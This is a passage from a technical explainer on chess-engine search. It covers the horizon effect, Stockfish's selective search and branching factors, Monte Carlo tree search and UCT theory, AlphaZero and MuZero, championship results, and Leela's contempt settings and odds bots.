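The maximum includes $e(p)$ because a player doesn't have to capture anything. This assumes the player has some quiet move that keeps the position about as good as it is now.

That assumption fails when the danger is a quiet move by the opponent. Hans Berliner named the resulting error the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), works through a position in which a program searches three plies and then considers captures.

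White's bishop on a4 is under attack from a pawn on b5. It can retreat to b3, but then Black's other pawn advances from c5 to c4 and traps it. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, gives the moves in modern notation:

- 1.Bb3 c4, followed by any White move. The three plies are over, and the quiescence search finds that Black can capture the bishop. The program scores this line as the loss of a bishop.
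- 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3. White has given up a pawn by attacking Black's knight, which Black has to deal with before taking the bishop. The three plies are over again, but the trapping move c4 is not a capture, so the quiescence search never considers it. The program scores this line as the loss of a pawn.

The program therefore plays 1.e5. After Black takes the pawn, the bishop is still in danger, so the program delays the loss again with 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, which gives up a rook for a bishop. The threatened bishop is then lost anyway. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

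Friedel tested commercial chess computers on similar positions in 1983. In one, Black could win easily by letting White take a rook. Many programs gave up four pawns, one after another, to delay the capture, and this turned the win into a draw.

Berliner also described a positive form of the effect, in which a program takes a small gain too early. In his example, White has a pawn close to promotion and can force it through by first making two bishop moves. If White advances the pawn at once, Black can give up a knight for it, leaving White to checkmate with only a bishop and knight, which is difficult. A three-ply search finds the gain of the knight but not the better plan, so the program advances the pawn immediately.

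One early remedy for the horizon effect was to search two plies further whenever a new best line appeared, to check that the reason for preferring it still held. Berliner pointed out that this catches only one-move threats, and that in general searching deeper moves the horizon without removing it. He proposed using the same rules in the main search and the quiescence search. Programs also search further after checks, which the Chessprogramming wiki describes as a way to reduce the effect.

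### Selective search

In the early 1970s, the best programs searched about five plies, and Berliner thought they were close to the limits of their method. His alternative, CAPS-II, considered only 1.5 to 3 moves per position on average and regularly searched to ten plies. It could solve tactical problems that were too deep for the other programs, but it didn't play complete games well.

Over the next decade, programs that examined every move did better than selective ones. Marsland reports that one of them, Belle, convincingly beat the selective program Chaos in a play-off for the 1980 computer world championship. Belle earned a US master rating in 1983. Another program, Cray Blitz, began with selective search, but the time saved often wasn't worth the risk. It switched to examining every move and won the championship in 1983.

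Modern engines are selective again. They use three main methods, all described in Stockfish's FAQ:

- Forward pruning skips a move because it looks bad, without the proof that alpha-beta pruning requires. The move gets another chance when iterative deepening reaches a greater depth.
- A reduction searches an unpromising move to a shallower depth. If the result is better than expected, the program can search the move again at full depth. This makes a reduction safer than pruning, but a shallow search can still miss the reason why a move is good.
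- An extension searches an important move, such as a check, deeper than the rest.

Null-move pruning, a common type of forward pruning, makes such a guess by letting the player to move pass, which the rules of chess forbid, and searching the resulting position to a reduced depth. If the player's score stays at or above beta even after the opponent gets two moves in a row, the program assumes that some legal move would do at least as well as passing, and it stops searching the position. The assumption is wrong when every legal move would make the player's position worse, which happens mainly in endgames.

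One of Berliner's examples shows the value of extensions. A former world champion, playing twenty games at once, found a forced checkmate that began with a queen sacrifice and lasted 19 plies. White's first eight moves were all checks, so Black had few legal replies, and following this one line takes far less work than searching every line to 19 plies. But White's ninth move was a quiet pawn move, which a selective program could easily skip.

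It isn't obvious why selective search works now when it failed in the 1970s and 1980s. Reductions are probably part of the reason, since they let a program correct some of its mistakes. Testing is probably another part. Stockfish's developers typically test proposed changes over tens of thousands of games to find out whether the time a rule saves outweighs the good moves it discards.

### What selective search saves and costs

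To measure how selective an engine is, the Stockfish developers count the positions it searches to reach a given depth and calculate

$$\text{effective branching factor}=(\text{number of positions})^{1/\text{depth}}.$$

This is roughly the number of moves the engine considers per position. The figures below come from a single search of the opening position by each version.

| Version | Positions searched to reach depth 49 | Effective branching factor |
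|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 10 | 120.6 billion | 1.68 |
| Stockfish 14 | 22.1 billion | 1.63 |
| Stockfish 15.1 | 0.84 billion | 1.52 |
| Stockfish 17 | 0.36 billion | 1.49 |

Stockfish 10 needed 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17. The factor also falls as a search gets deeper, from 1.95 at depth 20 to 1.49 at depth 50 for Stockfish 17. Each figure comes from one search, so small differences between versions mean little, such as Stockfish 16.1 needing more positions than Stockfish 16.

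Exact methods can't explain effective branching factors this low. With 35 moves per position, perfectly ordered alpha-beta search still has an effective branching factor of about 5.9, and the transposition table reduces this only a little. Nearly all the remaining difference comes from selective search.

"Depth 49" therefore means only that the engine is in round 49 of iterative deepening. Most lines stop well before 49 plies, and some go beyond. Versions also differ in how much they skip, so reaching the same depth with 338 times fewer positions doesn't make an engine 338 times more efficient.

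Games between versions give a better idea of the gain than counts of positions searched. Stockfish 14 needed 62 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49. But when Stockfish 17 had ten seconds, Stockfish 14 needed only about six times as long to play about as well. When Stockfish 17 had a minute, the developers put the factor at about 16. Even these figures include improvements in the evaluation function as well as in the search.

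Stockfish can also overlook a short checkmate because its search is selective. A mate in five takes nine plies, so an exact nine-ply search would always find it. With 35 moves per position and perfect move ordering, that search would examine 54 million final positions, which would take about a minute at a million positions a second.

Stockfish 17 examined only 3,415 positions to reach depth 9 from the opening position. Even if every position had only 20 legal moves, as the opening position does, the smallest exact search to that depth would have about 3.4 million final positions. Reusing results for repeated positions might reduce that to about 800,000, so Stockfish examined less than 1% as many positions as an exact search needs.

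The engine can easily skip a move needed for a mate if the mate begins with a sacrifice or depends on a quiet move. According to Stockfish's FAQ, the engine misses some short mates until it reaches high depths, although plain minimax would find them at much lower depths. But by skipping moves, Stockfish 17 reached depth 30 from the opening position after searching 6.3 million positions, about an eighth of the 54 million in the exact nine-ply search.

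The developers also measured the effect of selectivity across whole games. Stockfish normally finds an exact score only for the best move in the current position and shows that the others are no better, as with B and C in the earlier example. The MultiPV setting makes it find exact scores for several of the best moves. The developers compared engines that scored between one and five moves, first with searches limited to depth 18 and then with 60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds per move.

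| Moves scored fully | Elo change at fixed depth | Elo change at fixed time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +46 | −97 |
| 3 | +54 | −157 |
| 4 | +60 | −199 |
| 5 | +64 | −235 |

In an exact search to a fixed depth, scoring more moves would not change the value of the best move, so the gain of 64 Elo must come from the inexact parts of the search. With one line, Stockfish sometimes dismisses a move that turns out to be better when searched more fully.

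With a fixed time limit, scoring five moves leaves the engine less time to search the best line and makes it much weaker. Against the normal version, it would be expected to earn about 0.59 points per game at equal depth, but only 0.21 at equal time. Selective search therefore makes Stockfish less accurate at a given depth but more accurate for a given amount of computing time.

The loss of 235 Elo probably overstates how much selective search contributes, because even an exact program takes longer to score five moves than to find the best one. Turning off pruning and reductions while keeping the same time limit would be a cleaner test.

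## Monte Carlo tree search: averaging over sampled lines of play

Alpha-beta search scores a move by the value of the single position reached if both sides play their best. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which AlphaZero and Leela use, averages over many lines of play that begin with the move. Like Stockfish, MCTS searches selectively, but it chooses which lines to extend using statistics it collects during the search, whereas Stockfish uses rules for skipping and shortening lines.

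The name comes from an older version of the method, in which the program finished each line by playing random moves to the end of the game and recorded the result. This approach needs no evaluation function, so it suited Go, which has many more legal moves than chess and for which nobody had written a good evaluation function. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) credits this approach with producing the first program to reach master level on a small 9×9 board. AlphaZero and Leela replace the random moves with a neural network's estimate.

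### One simulation

The program stores a tree of the positions it has examined so far. For every move in the tree, it keeps the number of visits $n$, the average result $Q$ of those visits, and the probability $P$ that the network's policy gives the move. Each simulation then has four steps:

1. Select. The program starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest selection score, for both players, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
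2. Expand. It adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluate. The network estimates the position's expected score $v$ and gives a probability for each legal move. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result.
4. Back up. The program goes back along the path, adds one to each move's visits, and includes $v$ in each average (or $1-v$ for the other player's moves).

For example, if a move has averaged 0.40 over five visits and a sixth returns 0.70, its new average is (5 × 0.40 + 0.70)/6 = 0.45.

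When time runs out, the program normally plays the most visited move rather than the one with the highest average. A move with only a few visits can have the highest average because the network overrated one or two positions. A move can collect many visits only if its average stays high as the search goes deeper.

During training, the program needs more variety, so it may choose at random with probabilities based on the visit counts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula

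$$\pi(a)=\frac{n(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b n(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

With visit counts of 70, 25 and 5, a temperature $\tau$ of 1 gives probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. Lowering $\tau$ to ½ squares the counts and changes the probabilities to about 88%, 11% and 0.5%. Training then adjusts the network's policy to match these probabilities. A better policy improves the next search, which supplies better training targets.

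### The selection rule

AlphaZero selects the move with the highest value of

$$Q+c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+n},$$

where $N$ is the total number of visits to all moves in the position and $c$ is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried. With $c = 1.5$ and $N = 100$, three moves might have these scores:

| Move | $Q$ | $P$ | $n$ | Bonus | Selection score |
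|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.5 | 70 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 25 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The program searches C next, although C has the lowest average, because five visits are weak evidence that it is worse. If the next visits also average 0.40, C's bonus shrinks quickly. After six more visits, C's score is about 0.66 and the program turns to B. If the program instead finds a strong continuation during one of these visits, C's average rises and the program visits it more.

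A move to which the policy assigns a very low probability may go unvisited for many simulations. Suppose an unvisited move has a probability of 0.001 and its starting value is 0.3 below the leading selection score. With $c = 1.5$, its bonus closes the gap only after about 40,000 simulations. Relying on the policy therefore carries a risk similar to that of forward pruning in Stockfish, though a longer search will eventually try the move.

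### Why averages can approach minimax values

Suppose Black has two replies to a White move. White's expected score is 0.9 after the first and 0.2 after the second. The minimax value is 0.2, but equal numbers of visits to the two replies would give an average of 0.55. The selection rule avoids this by choosing Black's moves from Black's point of view, so most visits go to the second reply. If 5 of 100 visits go to the first reply, the average is 0.235, and if 10 of 1,000 do, it is 0.207.

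Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári turned this idea into a theorem. In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006), they introduced UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". It treats each position as a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts, where a gambler has to divide her plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. UCT has no policy network, and its selection score is

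$$Q+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}.$$

Because $\ln N$ keeps growing, a neglected move always gets another visit eventually, but these visits become rarer. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for a problem with a fixed number of steps, the error in the expected average at the root shrinks at least as fast as $\ln N/N$. The probability of choosing the wrong action also falls to zero.

Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on artificial two-player games in which every move has a hidden random value and the sign of the total decides the winner. UCT needed to examine about as many final positions as alpha-beta search to find the correct move, and the number grew at roughly the same rate, $b^{d/2}$. Plain sampling, which tries all moves equally often, kept choosing wrong moves at a substantial rate. The test favours averaging somewhat, because a good move adds to the total whatever happens later, whereas in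 chess one checkmate can outweigh every earlier advantage. They took this type of game from earlier work, where it served as a model of games such as Go, in which players count territory at the end.

### Guarantees with a finite amount of computation

Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng proposed an earlier method, sparse sampling, for planning with chance events and discounted rewards. Its guarantee doesn't require the program to run forever. The program samples a fixed number of random outcomes for every action, does the same from each of those outcomes, and continues to a fixed depth. It then works backwards, averaging over outcomes and taking the maximum over actions.

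The number of samples needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of states. An opinion poll works in a similar way, since its accuracy depends mainly on how many people it asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. The cost is exponential in the number of steps, however. For $K$ actions, a discount factor $\gamma$ and an allowed error $\varepsilon$, Kocsis and Szepesvári summarise the result as

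$$\text{depth}\propto\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},\qquad \text{width}\propto\frac{K}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}.$$

Two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed error of 0.1 give a depth of about 46 and a width of 200, if both constants of proportionality are 1. A tree of that size has about $10^{106}$ final states. Sparse sampling also doesn't shrink the tree in chess, because each move leads to exactly one position, so there are no chance outcomes to sample.

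UCT usually needs far less computation than this, but it can do much worse. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a tree in which the program can stop or continue at each step. With 20 steps, stopping immediately gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Continuing all 20 times gives 1. Until the program has done that once, every attempt to continue looks worse than stopping, so UCT spends nearly all its simulations on stopping immediately.

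The delay builds up from one step to the next. Suppose the program has reached some point $N$ times and continued from it $n$ times. In a tree of depth $D$, continuing has averaged at least $1/D$ less than stopping, and the program will continue again only if the exploration bonus covers the difference. With the constant that Coquelin and Munos used, this requires

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}\ge\frac1D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\ge e^{\,n/(2D^2)}.$$

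The number of visits required at one step therefore appears in the exponent for the step before it. This exponential bound is weak near the end of the tree, but the required visits still at least double with each step back towards the start. Once they reach several thousand, the exponential bound exceeds the one from doubling, and with 20 steps UCT needs more than $10^{10^{11}}$ simulations to find the reward of 1. Coquelin and Munos give a figure of $10^{156837}$ for a variant with a larger bonus. That figure is unreliable because they add up the exponents incorrectly, but the conclusion about ordinary UCT doesn't depend on it.

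They also proposed a safer rule, with a bonus that grows exponentially with the number of steps remaining. This prevents the extreme delay but makes the program try all actions almost equally often for a long time, even when one is obviously better.

The slot-machine problem also differs from planning. A gambler loses money on every bad play, so her rule should keep total losses low, whereas a planner loses nothing by simulating a bad move and only needs its final choice to be good. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best form of MCTS for programs that choose their actions one at a time.

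### Shallow traps in chess

Coquelin and Munos's tree is artificial, but averaging also works badly in some real chess positions. Ramanujan and colleagues studied traps, which are moves that let the opponent force a win within a few plies. After a level-5 trap, for example, the opponent can force checkmate in five plies. A six-ply minimax search would always detect the trap.

Such traps are common in chess. The researchers took 200 grandmaster games and 200 games in which a program chose two-thirds of the moves and the rest were random. They stopped each game at several points and checked whether the player to move could fall into a trap. At ply 47, the player could do so in roughly 12% of the grandmaster positions and as many as 15% of the others. In Go, by contrast, it is very unlikely that one move would end the game abruptly while another would let it continue for dozens of moves.

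The researchers then gave UCT as many positions to search as minimax would need to find the trap. UCT's values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a trap move should score −1. The results for four positions were:

| Trap | UCT's best move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| Level 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

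UCT ranked the trap move below its best move every time, but at levels 5 and 7 the difference was only about 0.01. Ramanujan and colleagues expected UCT to have even more trouble detecting a move that merely loses material, and they thought this was a major reason minimax programs were so much better at chess.

The scores stay high because they average over the opponent's replies. If one of the opponent's 30 replies wins and the others lead to equality, trying each reply once gives an average of −1/30, or about −0.03. The average won't fall much further until UCT identifies the winning reply, and at level 5 UCT has to do this again at each of the opponent's later moves.

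More computation didn't solve the problem for deeper traps. The researchers started UCT in the position after the trap move and let it search ten times as many positions as minimax needed. Its estimate for the level-3 trap soon fell to −1, but its estimates for levels 5 and 7 stayed above −0.15, although some runs found the win at level 7. UCT spent nearly 70% of its time searching more than five plies ahead for the level-5 trap, and nearly 95% searching more than seven plies ahead for the level-7 trap.

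These experiments used UCT without a learned policy. When a policy gives the winning reply a high probability, the search examines it almost immediately. A level-5 trap is a mate in three from the opponent's side, which the *Chessformer* network usually finds without any search. Such learned policies probably explain much of why MCTS succeeded in chess with AlphaZero after failing earlier. The weakness remains when the policy gives the winning reply a low probability, and attackers have exploited blind spots in Go programs that use the same kind of search.

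### What the visit counts optimise

DeepMind's researchers designed AlphaZero's selection rule by hand, without deriving it from any stated objective. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, later found an objective that it approximately maximises. Let $y$ be a set of probabilities for choosing among $k$ legal moves. The visit counts approach the $y$ that maximises

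$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\lambda\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{y(a)},\qquad \lambda=\frac{c\sqrt N}{k+N}.$$

The first sum is the expected score of a player who picks a move at random with probabilities $y$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $y$ departs from the network's policy $P$. It is infinite if $y$ gives zero probability to a move that has positive probability under $P$, so every such move keeps some chance of being picked. Swapping $P$ and $y$ in the divergence would give the information-cost formula found in some theories of limited agents.

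The best probabilities are

$$y(a)=\frac{\lambda P(a)}{\alpha-Q(a)},$$

with $\alpha$ chosen to make them add up to 1. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* counts one extra visit for each move to avoid dividing by zero. On that basis, the earlier example gives:

| Move | Share of visits | Optimum, $N=100$ | Optimum, $N=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69% | 58% | 82% |
| B | 25% | 30% | 15% |
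| C | 6% | 12% | 2% |

C has half as many visits as it should, so the selection rule chooses it next. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the optimum as the point where every move has the same selection score. Here that score would be about 0.65, compared with the current 0.63, 0.67 and 0.90. Each simulation lowers the highest score unless it finds something good, so the three scores move closer together.

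The last column assumes that the averages stay the same as the search continues. As $N$ grows, $\lambda$ falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, the network's policy matters less, and the optimum moves towards the action with the highest average. AlphaZero replaces the maximum over actions with a compromise between the network's policy and the search results. Grill and colleagues proved a similar result for UCT, with a different measure of distance between policies.

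If the optimum stayed fixed, no move's share of visits would end up more than $(k-1)/(k+N)$ from its optimal share, or about two percentage points for three moves and 100 simulations. In a real search the averages keep changing and the visit counts lag behind. If a simulation reveals a strong continuation after a move, that move may need many more visits before its count overtakes the others. With very few simulations, some moves get no visits.

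Grill and colleagues therefore calculated the optimum directly and used it in place of the visit counts. Their version beat the original on Atari video games and simulated control tasks, especially with few simulations per move. They didn't report results for chess, where a tournament program has time for many more simulations and the gain would probably be smaller.

### MCTS and alpha-beta engines in competition

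In DeepMind's 2018 match, AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, an average score of 0.57. It made up for searching fewer positions by evaluating them much better and using a policy to direct the search. Stockfish then used a hand-written evaluation function, and the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match did not isolate the effect of the search method.

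Leela, which volunteers built on AlphaZero's design, won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in 2019 and 2020. Stockfish adopted NNUE later in 2020 and has won every season since. In the 2025 final, it beat Leela by 57.5 to 42.5, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. That is a lead of about 53 Elo, almost exactly the margin by which AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2018. Leela lost one of the games by running out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug, according to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025).

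In 2026 Leela didn't reach the final. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* gives the qualifying scores as 35 points for Stockfish, 34 for a newer alpha-beta engine called Reckless, and 31 for Leela. Leela's seven opponents in that division were all alpha-beta engines, and it finished ahead of five of them. Stockfish then beat Reckless 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

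It isn't clear that Reckless is a harder opponent for Stockfish than Leela is. In the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, Blass (2026) notes that Leela scored between 41.5 and 48 points in its last six finals against Stockfish, always more than Reckless's 41. Another poster mentions that Leela scored 50% against Stockfish in the 2026 qualifying division, but the two engines played too few games there for this to mean much.

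Alpha-beta engines are currently stronger in championships by a modest margin, but the results don't establish that taking minimax values is better than averaging, because the engines differ in evaluation and hardware as well as search. Leela runs a large network on graphics processors, while Stockfish runs a small one on ordinary processors. Stockfish's network also learns from Leela's scores, so part of its strength comes from the rival approach. Running both kinds of search with the same network and the same amount of computation would separate these effects better.

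### MuZero: learning the model as well

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows each move. DeepMind's MuZero learns a substitute for them. One part of its network converts the current position into a list of numbers. A second part takes a list and a move, and predicts the next list and any immediate reward. A third estimates the value and policy from a list. MuZero runs the same kind of tree search on these lists instead of actual positions.

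Training adjusts the lists only to make the predicted rewards, values and policies accurate, so the lists don't have to describe the board, and they leave out any detail that doesn't affect those predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the result as a loop in which training improves the model, policy and value, and all three improve the next search.

MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess without using the rules inside its search, and it also learned Atari games, for which it had no rules to search with. In terms of expected utility, it approximates the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ as well as the values. This adds another source of error, because the search can return an average over lines of play that the real game would not allow. There is little reason to accept that risk in chess, where the rules are an exact model and take almost no computation to apply.

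## Opponents and hidden information

When an outcome depends on another player, the expected-utility formula needs a probability for each of that player's possible replies. Minimax puts all the probability on the reply that is worst for the program, and AlphaZero's search gradually concentrates on the replies that look best for the opponent. Both methods in effect assume an opponent who plays about as well as the program. Against weaker players, a program can often score more by predicting their mistakes. In games with hidden cards, the right response to a player's move depends on how that player would have acted with different cards, so assuming the worst reply isn't enough.

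### Perfect play and the best score

Suppose a particular opponent answers move $a$ with reply $r$ with probability $P(r\mid a)$. The expected score of the move is

$$E(a)=\sum_r P(r\mid a)\,V(a,r),$$

where $V(a,r)$ is the expected score from there on against this opponent. Minimax uses the lowest value over all replies instead of the average. Here are three moves in a drawn position:

| Move | What happens | Minimax value | Expected score |
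|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | The game is a draw | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probing | Correct play still draws, but the opponent blunders into a loss 10% of the time | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 |
| Trap | One reply wins for the opponent, who misses it with probability $q$ and then loses | 0 | $q$ |

Minimax rules out the trap and ranks the other two moves equally. Against this opponent, the probing move is better than the safe one, and the trap is the best move when $q$ is above 0.55. A player who thinks $q$ is 0.7 would therefore choose the trap, but if $q is really 0.3, the trap scores 0.25 less than the probing move.

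One chess-engine developer has argued that two kinds of perfect player would get very different results against Stockfish, and guessed that the gap would be thousands of Elo. A minimax-perfect player never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, but chooses arbitrarily among the remaining moves, so Stockfish could usually hold a draw. The other player knows how Stockfish will respond and maximises its own expected score, so it would play a losing move if Stockfish would miss the refutation.

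This is an opinion, since nobody can build either player. The second player by definition scores at least as well against Stockfish as anyone can, but the size of the gap between the two players is doubtful. If the minimax-perfect player drew every game against Stockfish, the two would have the same rating. To be rated 2,000 Elo above Stockfish, a player could drop only about one point in 100,000 games against it, and would have to predict its moves almost perfectly.

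A player can also look for difficult positions without knowing the opponent. One suggestion is to solve a version of chess in which the opponent plays a random legal move with a small probability $\varepsilon$. At the opponent's turn, the value becomes

$$V(p)=(1-\varepsilon)\min_m V(p\cdot m)+\varepsilon\,\text{mean}_m V(p\cdot m),$$

with every score taken from the player's side. Among drawn positions, this favours those where most replies lose. It is still a crude model of people, who rarely overlook the recapture of a queen but often overlook a quiet defensive move.

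### How Leela adjusts for a weaker opponent

Chess programmers use the word "contempt" for settings that make an engine take more risks against weaker players. Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, gives the example of asking Leela for openings that maximise White's winning chances against someone rated 400 points lower. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* defines the main setting as a simulated Elo advantage. The program uses it to adjust the network's probabilities of a win, draw and loss ($W$, $D$ and $L$):

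1. The network estimates $W$, $D$ and $L$ as usual.
2. The program fits a curve of the kind that Stockfish uses to turn scores into probabilities. Two numbers describe the fit:
$$s=\frac{2}{\ln(1/L-1)+\ln(1/W-1)},\qquad \mu=\frac{s}{2}\Big[\ln(1/L-1)-\ln(1/W-1)\Big].$$
Here $\mu$ measures how far the position favours Leela, with 0 for equality and 1 for an even chance of winning. The other number, $s$, measures how sharp the position is, meaning how easily either side could win.
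3. The program rescales $s$ to suit the players' general level. Weaker players make more mistakes, so $s$ rises and draws become less likely.
4. It adds an amount to $\mu$ that grows with the rating gap and is proportional to $s^2$, so the same gap matters much more in a sharp position.
5. It converts the new $\mu$ and $s$ back into probabilities, and the search uses the resulting expected score:
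$$W=\frac{1}{1+e^{(1-\mu)/s}},\qquad L=\frac{1}{1+e^{(1+\mu)/s}}.$$

The Leela project published the formula for $s$ in March 2023 as a possible measure of sharpness, according to the forum post *wdl and centipawn transition everywhere notes*. Ajedrecista discusses the squared version in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*.

Suppose the rating gap adds $0.5s^2$ to $\mu$, and the players' general level leaves $s$ unchanged. Two positions might then change as follows:

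| Position | $s$ | Win / draw / loss before | Expected score before | Win / draw / loss after | Expected score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.34 | 5% / 90% / 5% | 0.50 | 6% / 90% / 4% | 0.51 |
| Sharp | 1.36 | 30% / 35% / 35% | 0.475 | 46% / 33% / 21% | 0.62 |

Without the adjustment, Leela would choose the quiet position. With it, Leela prefers the sharp one, which is slightly worse against an equal opponent.

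Leela Chess Zero's contempt setting changes the scores at the ends of lines, but the search still gives the opponent strong replies along the way. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* warns that the search therefore still finds tactics beyond the stated playing strength. The setting also leaves the network's policy unchanged, so the developers recommend searching at least 10,000 positions to let the new scores affect the choice of move.

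The ratings also need calibration. The first version relied on results between engines, where a rating gap means something different than it does between people. To simulate a player rated 2700 against one rated 2300, users had to enter 2750 and 2550, according to Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024). A later version corrected this.

Leela can play very badly when it assumes an exaggerated rating gap between itself and its opponent. In a championship game in January 2023, it gave away several pieces and lost to a much weaker engine called Cheese. Engler (2023), in *Cheese*, explained that the setting assumed a gap of 660 Elo, of which the program used 60%. Leela's estimated winning chances were 80% both at the start of play and after several unsound sacrifices, so it had little reason to keep its pieces. The developers then capped the gap at 420.

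In the same discussion, the programmer H. G. Muller replied to Engler that contempt should keep the game complicated but never encourage an engine to give away material. That rule is too strong, because a sacrifice can raise the expected score if the opponent is likely to make a mistake, as in the trap example. But Muller was right that a larger advantage should count for more against the same opponent, since an estimate that stays at 80% after the engine loses several pieces isn't a useful model of any opponent.

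### Winning without a queen

Odds games, in which the stronger player starts without a piece, are a good test of contempt. Leela would presumably lose from such a position against perfect play whatever it did, so minimax gives no reason to prefer one move over another. The best move is the one that gives a human opponent the most chances to make a mistake.

The first odds bots, which play people on Lichess, used ordinary Leela networks with contempt. In March 2024, the knight-odds bot lost a match to grandmaster David Navara with two wins, two draws and six losses. Developers then trained networks specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers used knight-odds games between Leela and an engine that imitated strong human play. The new network scored 14 wins, two draws and two losses against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman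 in an unofficial match.

In December 2024, the bot beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, with six wins, seven draws and one loss. Its performance relative to its opponents rose by about 277 Elo, although 24 games are too few to measure this precisely. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), which reports both matches, attributes the improvement to the specialised network.

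A change to the search also helped the queen-odds bot. With ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, more computation eventually made the bot weaker, because the search found better replies for the opponent and no longer allowed for human mistakes. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) limits this improvement in the opponent's replies. In each position where the opponent is to move, the program searches normally for a set number of visits, then fixes the probabilities of the opponent's replies. If the visits are then split 70%, 25% and 5% among three replies, the program keeps choosing replies with those probabilities, even if it later finds that one loses. It continues to improve Leela's own moves as usual.

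| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

These are results at queen odds against one fixed opponent. Joshi reports that the change added about 150 Elo against people online.

By December 2025 the bots had played over a million games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs them on his home computers. The table below combines results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from Kaufman's forum post in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*.

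| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Alexei Sarana, a top grandmaster | 3 minutes + 1 second per move | 12.5–0.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | 3 minutes + 1 second | 14–20 |
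| Queen | Levy Rozman, an international master | 5 minutes + 3 seconds | 2–3 |

Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day, but he later won a prize that several other grandmasters had failed to win. A new challenge, in which Leela starts without either knight, began in March 2026.

At rook odds, the bot performed like a player rated about 2909 in blitz but only about 2321 in long games. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, in a long game, a player rated about 2400 would have an even chance against the bot at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. People make fewer mistakes when they have more time, so the best move against a player in blitz may be a bad one against the same player in a long game.

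The bot also loses points against weaker players because its model of the opponent is fixed. The model assumes an opponent strong enough to score 50%, so the bot often allows a draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept the draw, whereas stronger ones tend to play on, which gives the bot chances to win. In the Jerusalem event, the bot's performance rating was 2417 against titled players, compared with 2321 against all opponents.

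Results like these do not fit one ranking from strongest to weakest, because the better program in one setting can be the worse one in another. Stockfish is stronger than Leela in ordinary championship chess, but players who lose to the queen-odds bot report that they can easily beat Stockfish at the same handicap. This isn't a strict rock-paper-scissors cycle, because the games start from different positions.

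A strict cycle is also possible in principle. If a minimax-perfect player scored 0.52 against Stockfish and a player who predicts Stockfish's mistakes scored 0.70, the Elo formula would rate the second player 133 points higher and give it an expected score of 0.68 against the first. But if the second player made the same risky moves that work against Stockfish, it would lose to the first. Elo can't represent such a cycle because it gives each player a single number.

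### Why a hidden state has no value of its own

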